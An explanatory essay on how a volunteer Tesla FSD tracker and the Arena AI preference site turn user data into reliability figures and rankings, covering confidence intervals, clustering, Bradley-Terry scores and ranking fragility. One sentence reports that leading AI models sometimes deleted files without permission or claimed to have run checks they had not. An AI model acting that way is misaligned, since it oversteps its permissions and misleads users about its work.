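# Volunteer-run trackers and public preference arenas as evidence about AI reliability and safety

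## Volunteer-collected performance data and the claims made from them

Volunteer-collected performance data are records of how well a product works that its users make and pool in public, without the manufacturer or a regulator in charge. Two kinds have become prominent in artificial intelligence. An owner tracker is a public database where owners of a product log its use and failures. The best known is the FSD Community Tracker, which covers the driver-assistance software in Tesla cars. A preference arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of AI models and vote, usually before seeing the models' names. The site ranks the models by these votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began with chatbots and now also ranks systems that make images, write code or search the web.

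People with a great deal at stake cite both the tracker and the arena. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised tracker data in which highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 between two versions of the software, writing, "This is what exponential improvement looks like" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*). The electric-vehicle news site Electrek had noted Musk commenting on the tracker's data in 2024. Christian Senger, head of Volkswagen's autonomous-driving business, also praises the tracker as a benchmark, according to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*. In *Investing in LMArena*, which explains the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's investment in the chatbot site, Midha (2025) hoped that "Arena-tested" would become for AI what the Good Housekeeping seal, an American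 magazine's mark of approval, is for household goods.

### Who runs the two sources and who supplies the data

The tracker follows FSD (Supervised), Tesla software that steers, brakes and navigates while a human driver must stay ready to take over. Elias Martinez, one of the software's earliest testers, hosts the tracker, and a Canadian Tesla driver helped develop it. Drivers enter problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later. The top contributors get weekly recognition, which Hetzner says makes the logging something of a friendly competition.

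The FSD Community Tracker has few contributors. Roth extracted its records for *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post with data to June 2026, and found 387 testers across all major versions. The tracker's headline number, miles per critical disengagement, is the miles they logged divided by the critical disengagements they logged, so higher is better. A critical disengagement is a takeover that the driver classes as needed for safety, and the tracker's examples include avoiding an accident and running a red light. The service Teslascope launched a second public dashboard of FSD figures in April 2026, according to Basenor's *Teslascope Launches Public FSD Metrics Dashboard for V14.3.1*.

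Arena began as a student project by Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, then PhD students at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile on an investor's website. The site started collecting votes in April 2023, and by January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, according to its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In April 2025 the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). AI developers now pay the company to evaluate their models. Visitors still receive no money for their votes, but they get free use of the models in exchange. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* contrasts this arrangement with rivals that pay their graders. In January 2026 LMArena reported that users had cast 50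 million votes since its first funding round in May 2025.

Voting in a public preference arena takes little effort. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one and only then learns which models wrote them. A statistical model converts the votes into one score for each AI model. Developers use the results to improve and advertise their products, and businesses use them to choose a model.

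### Why people rely on volunteers

Tesla holds far better data than any volunteer could gather. It asks drivers to select a reason on the main screen after they take over, according to release notes listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*. But for years the company did not publish its disengagement counts. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, from 2025, reports that Tesla published total miles driven and a quarterly crash report that did not separate FSD from the simpler Autopilot. In autumn 2024 the company also issued monthly updates that mentioned improvements such as a fourfold gain in miles between disengagements, without giving the figures before and after the gain.

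Official records do not supply the missing data. California publishes yearly disengagement reports for companies that hold its autonomous-vehicle testing permits, and the latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). They do not cover driver-assistance products used by customers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes with such systems engaged, but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In a June 2026 letter, two US senators criticized the lack of mileage data and said that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts the details of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

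Tesla has since offered at least one number. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that on August 10, 2026 the company put FSD (Supervised) at over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. Roth put the tracker's June figure at about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. Tesla's figure is more than twelve times higher, though it should be lower, because interventions of all kinds ought to be more common than critical ones. The two figures are very unlikely to count the same events on the same kinds of drives. Without Tesla's definitions and raw counts, outsiders cannot reconcile them.

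Chatbots are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, but few benchmarks stay useful for long. As the best models approach full marks, the scores no longer separate them. Questions and answers also end up in the text on which later models train, so a high score may reflect memorization. Chiang and colleagues built a live site for both reasons, and because many everyday requests have no single right answer to mark against. Visitors to a live site supply new questions, which developers cannot study in advance. Midha, writing as an investor in the alternative, overstates a real problem when he calls static benchmarks "contaminated the moment they're published".

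### Four kinds of claim

In July 2025 Martinez used his own tracker against Tesla. The newest software version needed a critical takeover roughly every 340 miles, and he told Hetzner that the company should never have launched its robotaxi service in Austin, even with ten cars. Six months earlier Musk had held up the same database as proof of progress. Both could be right, since software can improve quickly and still be far from safe. They were making different kinds of claim, and it helps to separate four, in order of how much evidence each one needs:

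1. A failure can happen.
2. System A beats system B.
3. A system is improving.
4. A system fails at a stated rate and is therefore safe enough.

One trustworthy report is enough to show that a failure can happen. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes an August 2026 incident in which, according to the driver, a Tesla on version 14.3.7 almost hit a train because it did not stop for an active crossing. If the account is accurate, it doesn't matter how unusual the driver is or how many uneventful crossings went unrecorded. Only the facts of the case need checking, such as whether the software was engaged. Reports from AI users can be used in the same way. In October 2026, Arena used its users' sessions to report that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have performed checks that they did not. The same reasoning applies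 to successes. Electrek was unimpressed by Tesla's videos of faultless drives because they prove only that such drives are possible, which few people had denied.

Showing that one system beats another requires similar test conditions but not the true failure rate of either, because an error of the same proportion in both measurements cancels out. Preference arenas are strong here because both models answer the same question from the same visitor, who does not know their names. The result holds for that sort of visitor and question. Comparisons between cars are much looser. Hetzner compared Tesla's 724 highway miles with the 17,311 miles between interventions last reported for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Tesla owners had chosen where to drive and when to take over, while Waymo's figure came from another fleet in other places. The gap is more than twentyfold, which is probably too large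 for these differences to explain, but they would make a 20 percent gap inconclusive.

Comparing a system with its own past shows that it is improving only if the drivers, roads and recording habits stay the same while the software changes. Musk's example meets this condition poorly. The highway figure rose more than eightfold, but Martinez's city figure rose only from 21 to 40 miles. Tesla had recently replaced hand-written highway code with the kind of neural network that already handled city streets, and Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* argued that a one-time transfer of old work was being treated as a rate of growth. In any case, two data points cannot establish an exponential curve.

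Shifts in where people drive can also create or hide a trend. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that city miles rose from 36% of FSD driving in the company's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report. As an invented example, if the software went 500 miles between critical disengagements on highways and 100 in cities, that shift would lower the overall figure from 205 miles to 187, a 9% drop with no change in the software.

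The claim that a system is safe enough because it fails at a stated rate requires the most evidence. It needs an accurate rate, a threshold, and a known link between the event people count and the harm they fear. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads the FSD programme, has proposed as a threshold that miles per critical intervention should match the miles humans drive between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000. The tracker's figure was then 342 miles. That is discouraging for anyone who wants the cars to drive unsupervised, but even a perfectly measured 342 would not give the crash rate of an unsupervised car, because nobody knows how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

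An arena's ranking cannot support this fourth claim. Votes on which of two answers people like better are evidence for something narrower, and the scores are purely relative. The formula that Chiang and colleagues use implies that adding the same amount to every model's score would leave the predicted result of every match unchanged. The top model may therefore be dependable or just the least bad of a poor field. LMArena nonetheless described itself in May 2025 as a space for "evaluating and improving AI reliability", and Midha looked forward to hospitals trusting AI diagnoses.

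### Terms for what can go wrong

The *target population* is the set of people, drives or tasks that a claim is about, as opposed to those in the data. In December 2022 Electrek compared 72,000 self-reported miles with the more than 60 million that owners had driven on FSD, or about one mile in 830. For a claim about FSD in general, all of those 60 million-plus miles are the target population. The small fraction matters little by itself, since a good opinion poll reaches a smaller share of voters, but the claim can be wrong if the logged miles differ from the rest.

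Self-selection can bias volunteer-collected data when the people who choose to take part differ from the target population in ways related to the result. Roth acknowledges that the tracker's contributors tend to be experienced, motivated users. An experienced driver may switch the software off before a junction they know it handles badly, so no failure occurs there for the log to record.

*Reporting bias* is a systematic difference between what happened and what participants recorded. For example, a driver who admires Tesla might brake for a red light, decide that the car was probably about to stop anyway, and record the takeover as non-critical. Recruiting more typical drivers would not remove this bias if they judged their cars just as leniently.

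*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both of the things being compared. For example, drivers can switch FSD off when it rains, and rain also causes crashes. Manual driving then includes more of the wet miles, so FSD's crash rate looks better partly because of the weather. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, part of its evidence for European regulators, separates crashes by road type, but Tesla acknowledges there that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, any of which may influence when people turn the system on.

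A *confidence interval* expresses how far chance alone could have moved a figure. Statisticians calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval around Musk's highway figure, which Electrek gives as 723 miles per critical disengagement, is wide. According to Electrek, the tracker held only about 8,000 miles on the new version when he shared the figure. Even if all those miles had been on highways, that would mean about eleven critical disengagements. If disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, eleven of them are compatible with anything from roughly 410 to 1,460 miles per disengagement, and the real interval was wider because some of the miles were in cities. A month later, with almost twice the data, the figure had dropped to 624, which is well inside that range and no sign that the software had got worse. The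 rise from 85 is too large for luck to be a likely explanation, so the argument over Musk's claim depends on the change in highway software and on who was driving where.

Confidence intervals account only for random error. More data make them narrower but do not remove self-selection, reporting bias or confounding. With 50 million votes, Arena can estimate very precisely what its visitors prefer, but that precision does not show how far other people would agree with them.

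## How an owner tracker turns drives into a reliability figure

In an invented example, an owner switches on FSD (Supervised) at home for her 18-mile commute. The car is slow to move at a green light, so she taps the accelerator. Further on, it moves into the wrong lane for her route, and she takes the wheel and steers back. Near the office, it starts to roll through a red light, and she brakes hard. She logs all three events in the car and uploads them that evening. The public dashboard refreshes every three hours and adds them at the next refresh.

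### What counts as a failure

The FSD Community Tracker defines three main kinds of event, and her commute contains one of each:

- *Critical disengagement*: the driver takes over for safety. Besides accidents and red lights, the tracker's examples include stop signs and driving on the wrong side of the road.
- *Non-critical disengagement*: the driver takes over for some other reason, such as a wrong lane, courtesy to other drivers or a problem with merging.
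- *Intervention*: the driver nudges the system without taking over, using a tap of the accelerator, the scroll wheel or the turn signal.

A driver can disengage with the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator counts as a disengagement only when the driver has to do it to avoid being hit from behind after heavy phantom braking (braking for no real obstacle). The tracker's terms also cause confusion elsewhere, because Tesla's executives and many journalists say "critical intervention" for what the tracker calls a critical disengagement. In the tracker, an intervention is the mildest category and never enters the headline figure.

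Drivers judge whether an event was critical. The tracker lists merge issues as non-critical, but a bad merge can also be a near-collision. If drivers reclassified one in ten critical events as non-critical, a figure of 340 miles per critical event would rise to 378 with no change in the software.

The commute adds 18 miles and one critical disengagement to the totals. Uneventful drives matter just as much, because the tracker divides total miles by total critical disengagements. Drivers lower the figure if they upload only their bad days and raise it if they forget to log failures.

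### The headline measures

The dashboard shows miles per critical disengagement, both for all roads and for city streets alone. It also shows the share of drives with no critical disengagement and the share with no disengagement of any kind. In mid-2026, Roth extracted these values by software version. The percentages cover testers with at least 50 miles.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
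|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Some of the dashboard's other measures are rough. Its "estimated distance" without disengagements subtracts the number of disengagements from the number of miles, so 1,000 miles with 20 disengagements scores 98%. Because this counts each disengagement as one mile, the same driving measured in kilometres would score 98.8%.

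Version 14.1 stands out in the table, with a figure more than twenty times that of 13.2 and more than five times that of its successor. Before attributing the difference to the software or the drivers, we should check how much of it chance could have produced.

### How far chance can move the figure

The usual method uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. The 95% confidence interval for μ runs from the value at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability to the value at which a count at least as low has a 2.5% probability. Dividing the miles driven by those two values gives the range for miles per event.

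In mid-2025 the tracker had data on about 40,000 miles driven with version 13.2.9, with roughly one critical disengagement per 340 miles, or about 118 in total. That count is compatible with an expected count between about 98 and 141, which corresponds to one disengagement every 280 to 410 miles, roughly. Chance could not explain the observed rate if the car actually needed a takeover only every 1,000 miles.

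The width of the interval relative to the estimate depends on the number of events, not the number of miles. With 100 events, the true value probably lies within about a fifth of the published figure. With ten, it could be half the figure or double it. With two, the figure is nearly useless. For example, if version 14.1's 9,300 miles per critical disengagement rested on two events (an assumed count), the testers would have driven about 18,600 miles, and the interval would run from roughly 2,600 to 77,000 miles per event. A third event the next morning would have cut the figure to about 6,200.

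Even the low end of this wide range is above the 1,642 miles of version 14.2, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop between the two versions. The change in who was driving, and where, is a plausible explanation.

Roth describes the interval around the 14.1 figure as extremely wide, as one would expect, but the code for the chart draws it from 9,138 to 9,388. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving. The plotted bars therefore do not show the chance variation in a small count, and anyone who reads them as ordinary confidence intervals will mistake the least certain number on the chart for the most certain.

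### Why one measure jumps while another barely moves

Between versions 14.1 and 14.2, miles per critical disengagement fell by 82%, while the share of drives without a critical disengagement fell from 99.8% to 98.9%. Roth takes the small change in the share of drives as a sign that the drop in miles per critical disengagement was largely an artefact.

The two measures contain almost the same information, though. If the average drive is *d* miles and a fraction *p* of drives has one critical disengagement, then miles per critical disengagement equals *d*/*p*. The fraction of drives with a critical disengagement rose by a factor of 5.5, from 0.2% to 1.1%, while miles per critical disengagement fell by a factor of 5.6. The figures for both versions imply an average drive of about 18 miles, and the other rows of the table imply 14 to 19 miles.

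The share of clean drives looks stable because nothing happens on almost all drives. When failures are rare, even a large difference in failure rate barely changes the share. A system that fails on one drive in 100 scores 99%, and one that fails on one drive in 10,000 scores 99.99%. Miles per event shows the hundredfold difference between those two systems, but it also magnifies the effect of luck. Two critical events in 1,000 drives give a 95% interval of about 99.3% to 99.98% for the share of clean drives. The failure rate at one end of that narrow interval is thirty times the rate at the other, the same ratio as in the range from 2,600 to 77,000 miles per event.

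A tracker can get a steadier measure, and detect changes sooner, by counting more common events. The share of drives with at least one disengagement of any kind rose from 17% on version 14.2 to 35.5% on version 14.3, an increase Roth traces to a single build, 14.3.2. The share with a critical event hardly changed. Most of the common events involve lanes, navigation or driving manners, so they are weaker evidence about safety.

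### When events come in bunches

Poisson intervals assume that events are independent, but takeovers on real roads are not. A driver who passes the same confusing junction on every commute may log the same failure ten times. The tracker uses such repeats to estimate which problems Tesla has fixed, looking for disengagements of the same type within 110 metres of each other.

Repeats of this kind add less information than the same number of independent events. If the 118 events on version 13.2.9 had come in groups of four, each from one driver with one recurring problem, they would amount to only about 30 independent events, and the interval would widen from 280–410 miles to roughly 240–500. In general, if the count's variance is *f* times the Poisson variance, the interval becomes about √*f* times as wide. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion.

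Clustered disengagements can make a chance difference look like a real trend. Electrek reported in 2025 that version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles per critical disengagement, while the other 13.2 updates had averaged over 500 across more than 50,000 miles, and concluded that the system had been getting worse. Those averages correspond to about 117 critical disengagements for version 13.2.9 and 100 for the other updates. If all of them were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in 200 comparisons. If they came in groups of four, chance would produce it in about one in six, and the evidence for a regression would be weak.

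The strength of the clustering in practice is harder to establish. Roth found that 76% of testers' records on version 14 contain no critical disengagement, but this doesn't show that a minority of testers is especially prone to failures. If identical drivers in identical cars each drove about 535 miles, with an average of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, about 76% of their records would also contain none.

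The regional figures are better evidence. Roth lists seven US states and one Canadian province where the tracker has no critical disengagements, from Tennessee at 5,021 miles to Nevada at 21,363. If these values are the miles logged in each place, as the label "lower bounds" implies, they total over 99,000 miles. At the overall version 14 rate, about 51 critical disengagements would be expected over that distance. Oregon, by contrast, had one every 80 miles and California one every 345. Selecting the places with none after the fact exaggerates the contrast, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. The rate must vary widely between places, drivers or logging habits, and regional totals cannot separate these. For example, one owner who logged many miles in Nevada and never marked a disengagement as critical could produce that state's record of zero.

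A sounder interval would treat the driver as the unit of evidence. To calculate one with the bootstrap method, an analyst draws drivers at random from the list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. The analyst then recalculates miles per critical disengagement and repeats the process a few thousand times. If the result varies widely depending on whether two or three particular drivers are drawn, the published figure mostly reflects those drivers' results. The method requires each driver's miles and critical disengagements, which the headline totals do not include.

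### What a clean record can prove

With no events, miles per event is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero, but the miles still provide evidence about the failure rate. If a system fails on average once every *m* miles, the probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is e^(−n/m). That probability falls to 5% when *n* is about three times *m*. So after *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

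Nevada's 21,363 miles without a critical disengagement therefore support a claim of at least 7,100 miles per critical disengagement there. Roth's minimum of 21,363 is three times too high, even before allowing for clustering.

Tesla's head of FSD proposed a threshold of one critical intervention per 700,000 miles. By the same rule, showing that the software does at least that well would take 2.1 million miles without a critical disengagement. Electrek put the tracker's whole database in 2025 at "hundreds of thousands of miles", spread across years of different versions, with 40,000 on the newest, 13.2.9. The miles need to come from the version that the claim is about, so the volunteers would have needed more than fifty times as many on 13.2.9.

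The 2.1 million miles are enough only if no event occurs along the way, and a single event raises the requirement to about 3.3 million. A system that exactly met the threshold would have only a 5% chance of driving 2.1 million miles without an event. To have an 80% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 9.4 million miles. A few hundred hobbyists can show within weeks that a system falls far short of such a standard, but they cannot show that it meets the standard.

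Tesla's own clean records also fall short of the threshold. The company told investors in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). It also reports over 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. Taken at face value, these records support rates no worse than one notable incident per 127,000 miles and one such collision per 264,000 miles. Both bounds depend on Tesla's decisions about which incidents are notable and which collisions are due to FSD.

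### Other volunteer trackers

Some community projects don't rely on the driver's account. The FSD Database, which the Tesla influencer Omar Qazi built, uses telemetry, data that the car records itself, and measures distance to a tenth of a mile, according to ClubAlfa. It became known for long streaks without an intervention. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove 10,000 Miles Without Human Help* (2025) describes how an owner named David Moss passed 10,000 miles across 24 states without one, and he later reached 20,000. Telemetry records takeovers that a driver might forget to report, but it cannot by itself show whether safety required them. A record streak is a poor basis for the rule of three, because people hear about it only after it has succeeded. If 387 drivers each covered 10,000 miles in cars that needed a critical takeover every 1,950 miles on average, about two of them would be expected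 to finish without one.

Robotaxi Tracker, a project by the engineering student Ethan McKanna, follows driverless taxis. McKanna first reverse-engineered Tesla's ride-hailing app and found 32 cars in Austin, according to Futurism's *Small Time*. The project now relies mainly on riders whose apps log trips automatically. In August 2026 it recorded 170 Austin rides over two weeks in 54 cars, all without a safety monitor on board, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. A week earlier it had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets. Part of the increase came from McKanna's switch to better sources, so the count rose faster than the fleet did. McKanna had also spent that summer as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team. *Robotaxi Tracker*, McKanna's description of the project, lists licence plates, trips, miles, photos and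 waiting times, with badges for the busiest contributors, but no log of failures. Such a project can estimate how many cars are running and how far they go, which Tesla does not disclose, but it can't provide the failure count needed to calculate miles per failure. When one of the Austin cars drove through a line of plastic posts that August, the public learned of it from a passenger's video.

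## How a preference arena turns votes into a ranking

A preference arena records people's choices between two answers, rather than miles or failure counts. Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site picks two models and shows their letters side by side, without names. The visitor presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, the site shows the models' names and picks new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

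Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, at least for visitors who don't recognize a model by its style. Only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also discarded conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since a visitor could otherwise ask a model its name. They had visitors compare answers rather than score them out of ten because thousands of strangers would not apply the same scoring standard.

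### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a single number and predicts the result of any match from the difference between two of them. On Arena's scale, which resembles the one used in chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56 of decisive votes, about 64%. A 20-point lead means about 53%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

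A program finds the scores that make the votes actually cast most probable. Formally, it maximizes the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the predicted probability of the voter's choice. Arena used to report Elo scores, the kind used in chess, which change after every match and so depend on the order of the matches. The Bradley-Terry calculation instead uses all the votes at once. Researchers applied four ranking methods to the same crowdsourced votes and got different results, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

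A single score per model fit the early data well, although it could have distorted the results. In the battles that Chiang and colleagues tabulated, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 68% of the time, and the older GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 59% of the time. These win rates correspond to odds of 2.13 and 1.44. The odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so GPT-4 Turbo should have odds of 3.06 against Claude 2.1 and win 75% of their battles. It won 76% of about 3,050 actual battles.

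The formula cannot represent a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 64% of the time, all three would get the same score and the formula would predict 50% for every match. Milder versions of this problem are probably common. For example, the score of a model that writes good code and bad poetry depends on how many visitors want poems.

The original model has only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Its leaderboard also has a version without ties, in which the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes (one has 15,792 instead of 20,779). A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes if the ranking leaves ties out, but about 69% if ties count as half-wins and make up a quarter of all votes.

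### Why the score contains no failure rate

"Both are bad" is the only button that lets a visitor report that a model failed outright. The ranking formula has only three outcomes (win, loss and tie), and a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie. A tie between two excellent answers therefore has the same effect on the scores as a tie between two useless ones.

Arena votes can reflect the gap between two models' failure rates without showing how high those rates are. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer is either right or wrong, and that voters always prefer a right answer to a wrong one but otherwise pick at random. If model A fails with probability *a* and model B with probability *b*, A wins with probability ½ + (*b* − *a*)/2. A therefore gets 53% of the votes, a lead of about 20 rating points, whether the failure rates are 1% and 7% or 61% and 67%.

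Rare failures barely affect the ranking. If A fails once in 1,000 answers and B once in 100, A wins 50.45% of the votes and leads by three rating points. That tenfold difference in failures would matter greatly in a hospital. It would take about 47,000 direct contests between them before a 95% interval around A's share of the votes excluded an even split. These figures assume that voters can tell a wrong answer from a right one, which real voters often can't.

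Only the differences between scores matter, so Chatbot Arena could choose any reference point. It gave an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it.

### How secure first place is

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. A seven-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of decisive votes between the two. On prompts about software and IT, its lead was one point.

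In a snapshot from autumn 2026, the leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1,522 from 20,779. Chance can easily produce a gap this small. For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength, the 95% margin of error in points is roughly 680 divided by the square root of its number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. This formula gives margins of 10 points for the leader and 5 for the runner-up, the same values Arena published. If the true gap is four points, establishing it would take roughly 58,000 votes for each model.

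Arena has shown this uncertainty since November 2025 as a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank a model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. The leader's interval in that snapshot ran from 1,516 to 1,536. Two other models' intervals reached above 1,516, so the leader's rank spread was 1 to 3. The method is cautious, because a direct test would separate the leader from the third model, which was 15 points behind, while the combined margin for that comparison is about 12. Even so, it is much safer to say that the leader is among the top three than that it is first.

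Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes an analyst would have to delete to change the ranking, even if nobody had manipulated the votes. Testing every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes with the largest estimated effect and recalculated all the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms every ranking change they report, but the estimates can miss others, so a ranking that passes the test may still change if a few votes are deleted.

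Deleting two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview as the top model. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the change in a model's score depends on the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a model is predicted to win 90% of its matches against a weak opponent, a loss to that opponent lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal. A later model, GPT-5.1, rated both votes as untypical of what users would prefer.

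Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other arenas, on two sports, and on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges:

| Data | Votes or matches | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
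| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Measuring the deleted votes as a percentage of all votes makes an arena's ranking look more fragile than it is, because most votes don't involve the top two models. In the autumn 2026 snapshot, deleting about 50 of the leader's wins over equally strong models would erase its four-point lead. Those wins are more than 1% of the leader's own votes but only about 0.0005% of all votes on the leaderboard. A low percentage mostly reflects a near-tie at the top. It doesn't prove that the votes are poor, since basketball rankings also get low percentages and nobody votes on who won a game.

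Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did better because of its expert judges and questions, but they also found that sensitivity depends on the size of the gap between models. MT-bench compared only six models, and with so few the gaps are likely to be wider, so the experts may deserve less of the credit.

Ranking models by their confidence intervals, as Arena does, does not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues still found arenas where deleting a small share of the votes meant that the sole leader no longer held first place alone. Any rule with a cut-off will have borderline cases. They recommend asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones. Requests for poems and film recommendations were among the most common on the early site, and votes on them may reflect little more than taste.

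### What random assignment protects

The site chose the two models at random for the visitor with the broken boiler, as it does for every battle. Over thousands of battles, each model is therefore judged by about the same mix of programmers, poets and careless voters. This protects comparisons inside the arena from confounding, because a model can get easier questions or kinder judges only by chance, which the confidence intervals cover.

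In an owner tracker, versions are not assigned at random and drivers know which version they have, so the FSD Community Tracker could not show how much of the 82% drop between versions 14.1 and 14.2 came from a change in drivers. If Tesla assigned versions to cars at random and hid the version number, most of that doubt would disappear, even with the same few hundred enthusiasts driving.

The site doesn't have to draw every pair of models equally often, as long as it knows each pair's probability. Chiang and colleagues paired models of similar strength more often, because it was hardest to tell which of those was better. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability, so a vote on a pair drawn four times as often as another counted a quarter as much. Arena now usually gives public models an equal chance of being drawn, with some adjustments, and still reweights the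 votes. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. At that minimum, the score's margin of error is still more than 20 points either way.

Random assignment doesn't make Arena's visitors representative of people who never use the site. It also doesn't prevent bias that arises after the models are drawn. Some visitors leave without voting, and if they leave more often when one kind of model is slow or long-winded, the remaining votes are no longer a fair sample of the battles. Models available at different times also receive different prompts. A model that Arena retired in 2024 has never answered a question from 2026, so its place in the ranking depends on indirect comparisons through a chain of models whose time on Arena overlapped.

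Arena itself found two biases when it widened its sources of votes. Since March 2026 it has converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula. The calculation estimates the size of each bias from the votes and removes it from the scores, but it can only correct for biases that someone has thought to look for.

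### Agent Arena and causal tracing

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't use new pairwise votes. AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to July 2026, uses models trained on past votes to help rank other models. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, departs further from the original design. It ranks agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. A job can run to hundreds of turns, and few people would supervise two jobs at once just to cast a vote.

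A visitor to Agent Arena works with one randomly chosen model, whose name the site does not reveal even afterwards. Arena (2026) extracts measurements from the record of the session and compares the averages for different models, a method that it calls causal tracing. In effect, it is a randomized trial in which the models are the treatments. At launch, the ranking combined five signals:

- *Confirmed success*: whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
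- *Praise versus complaint*: whether the user wrote more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
- *Steerability*: whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- *Bash recovery*: how many further commands the agent needed to get past its own error on the command line (Bash is a common command-line program).
- *Tool hallucination*: whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

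For each signal, let Y_i be the outcome of session *i* and T_i the model that the session received. The site drew that model with probability p_i(T_i). In a baseline where all models are equally likely, the probability would be q(T_i). Each session gets the weight w_i = q(T_i)/p_i(T_i), and the estimated effect of model *t* is

τ̂_t = [Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i, over sessions with T_i = t] − [Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i, over all sessions]

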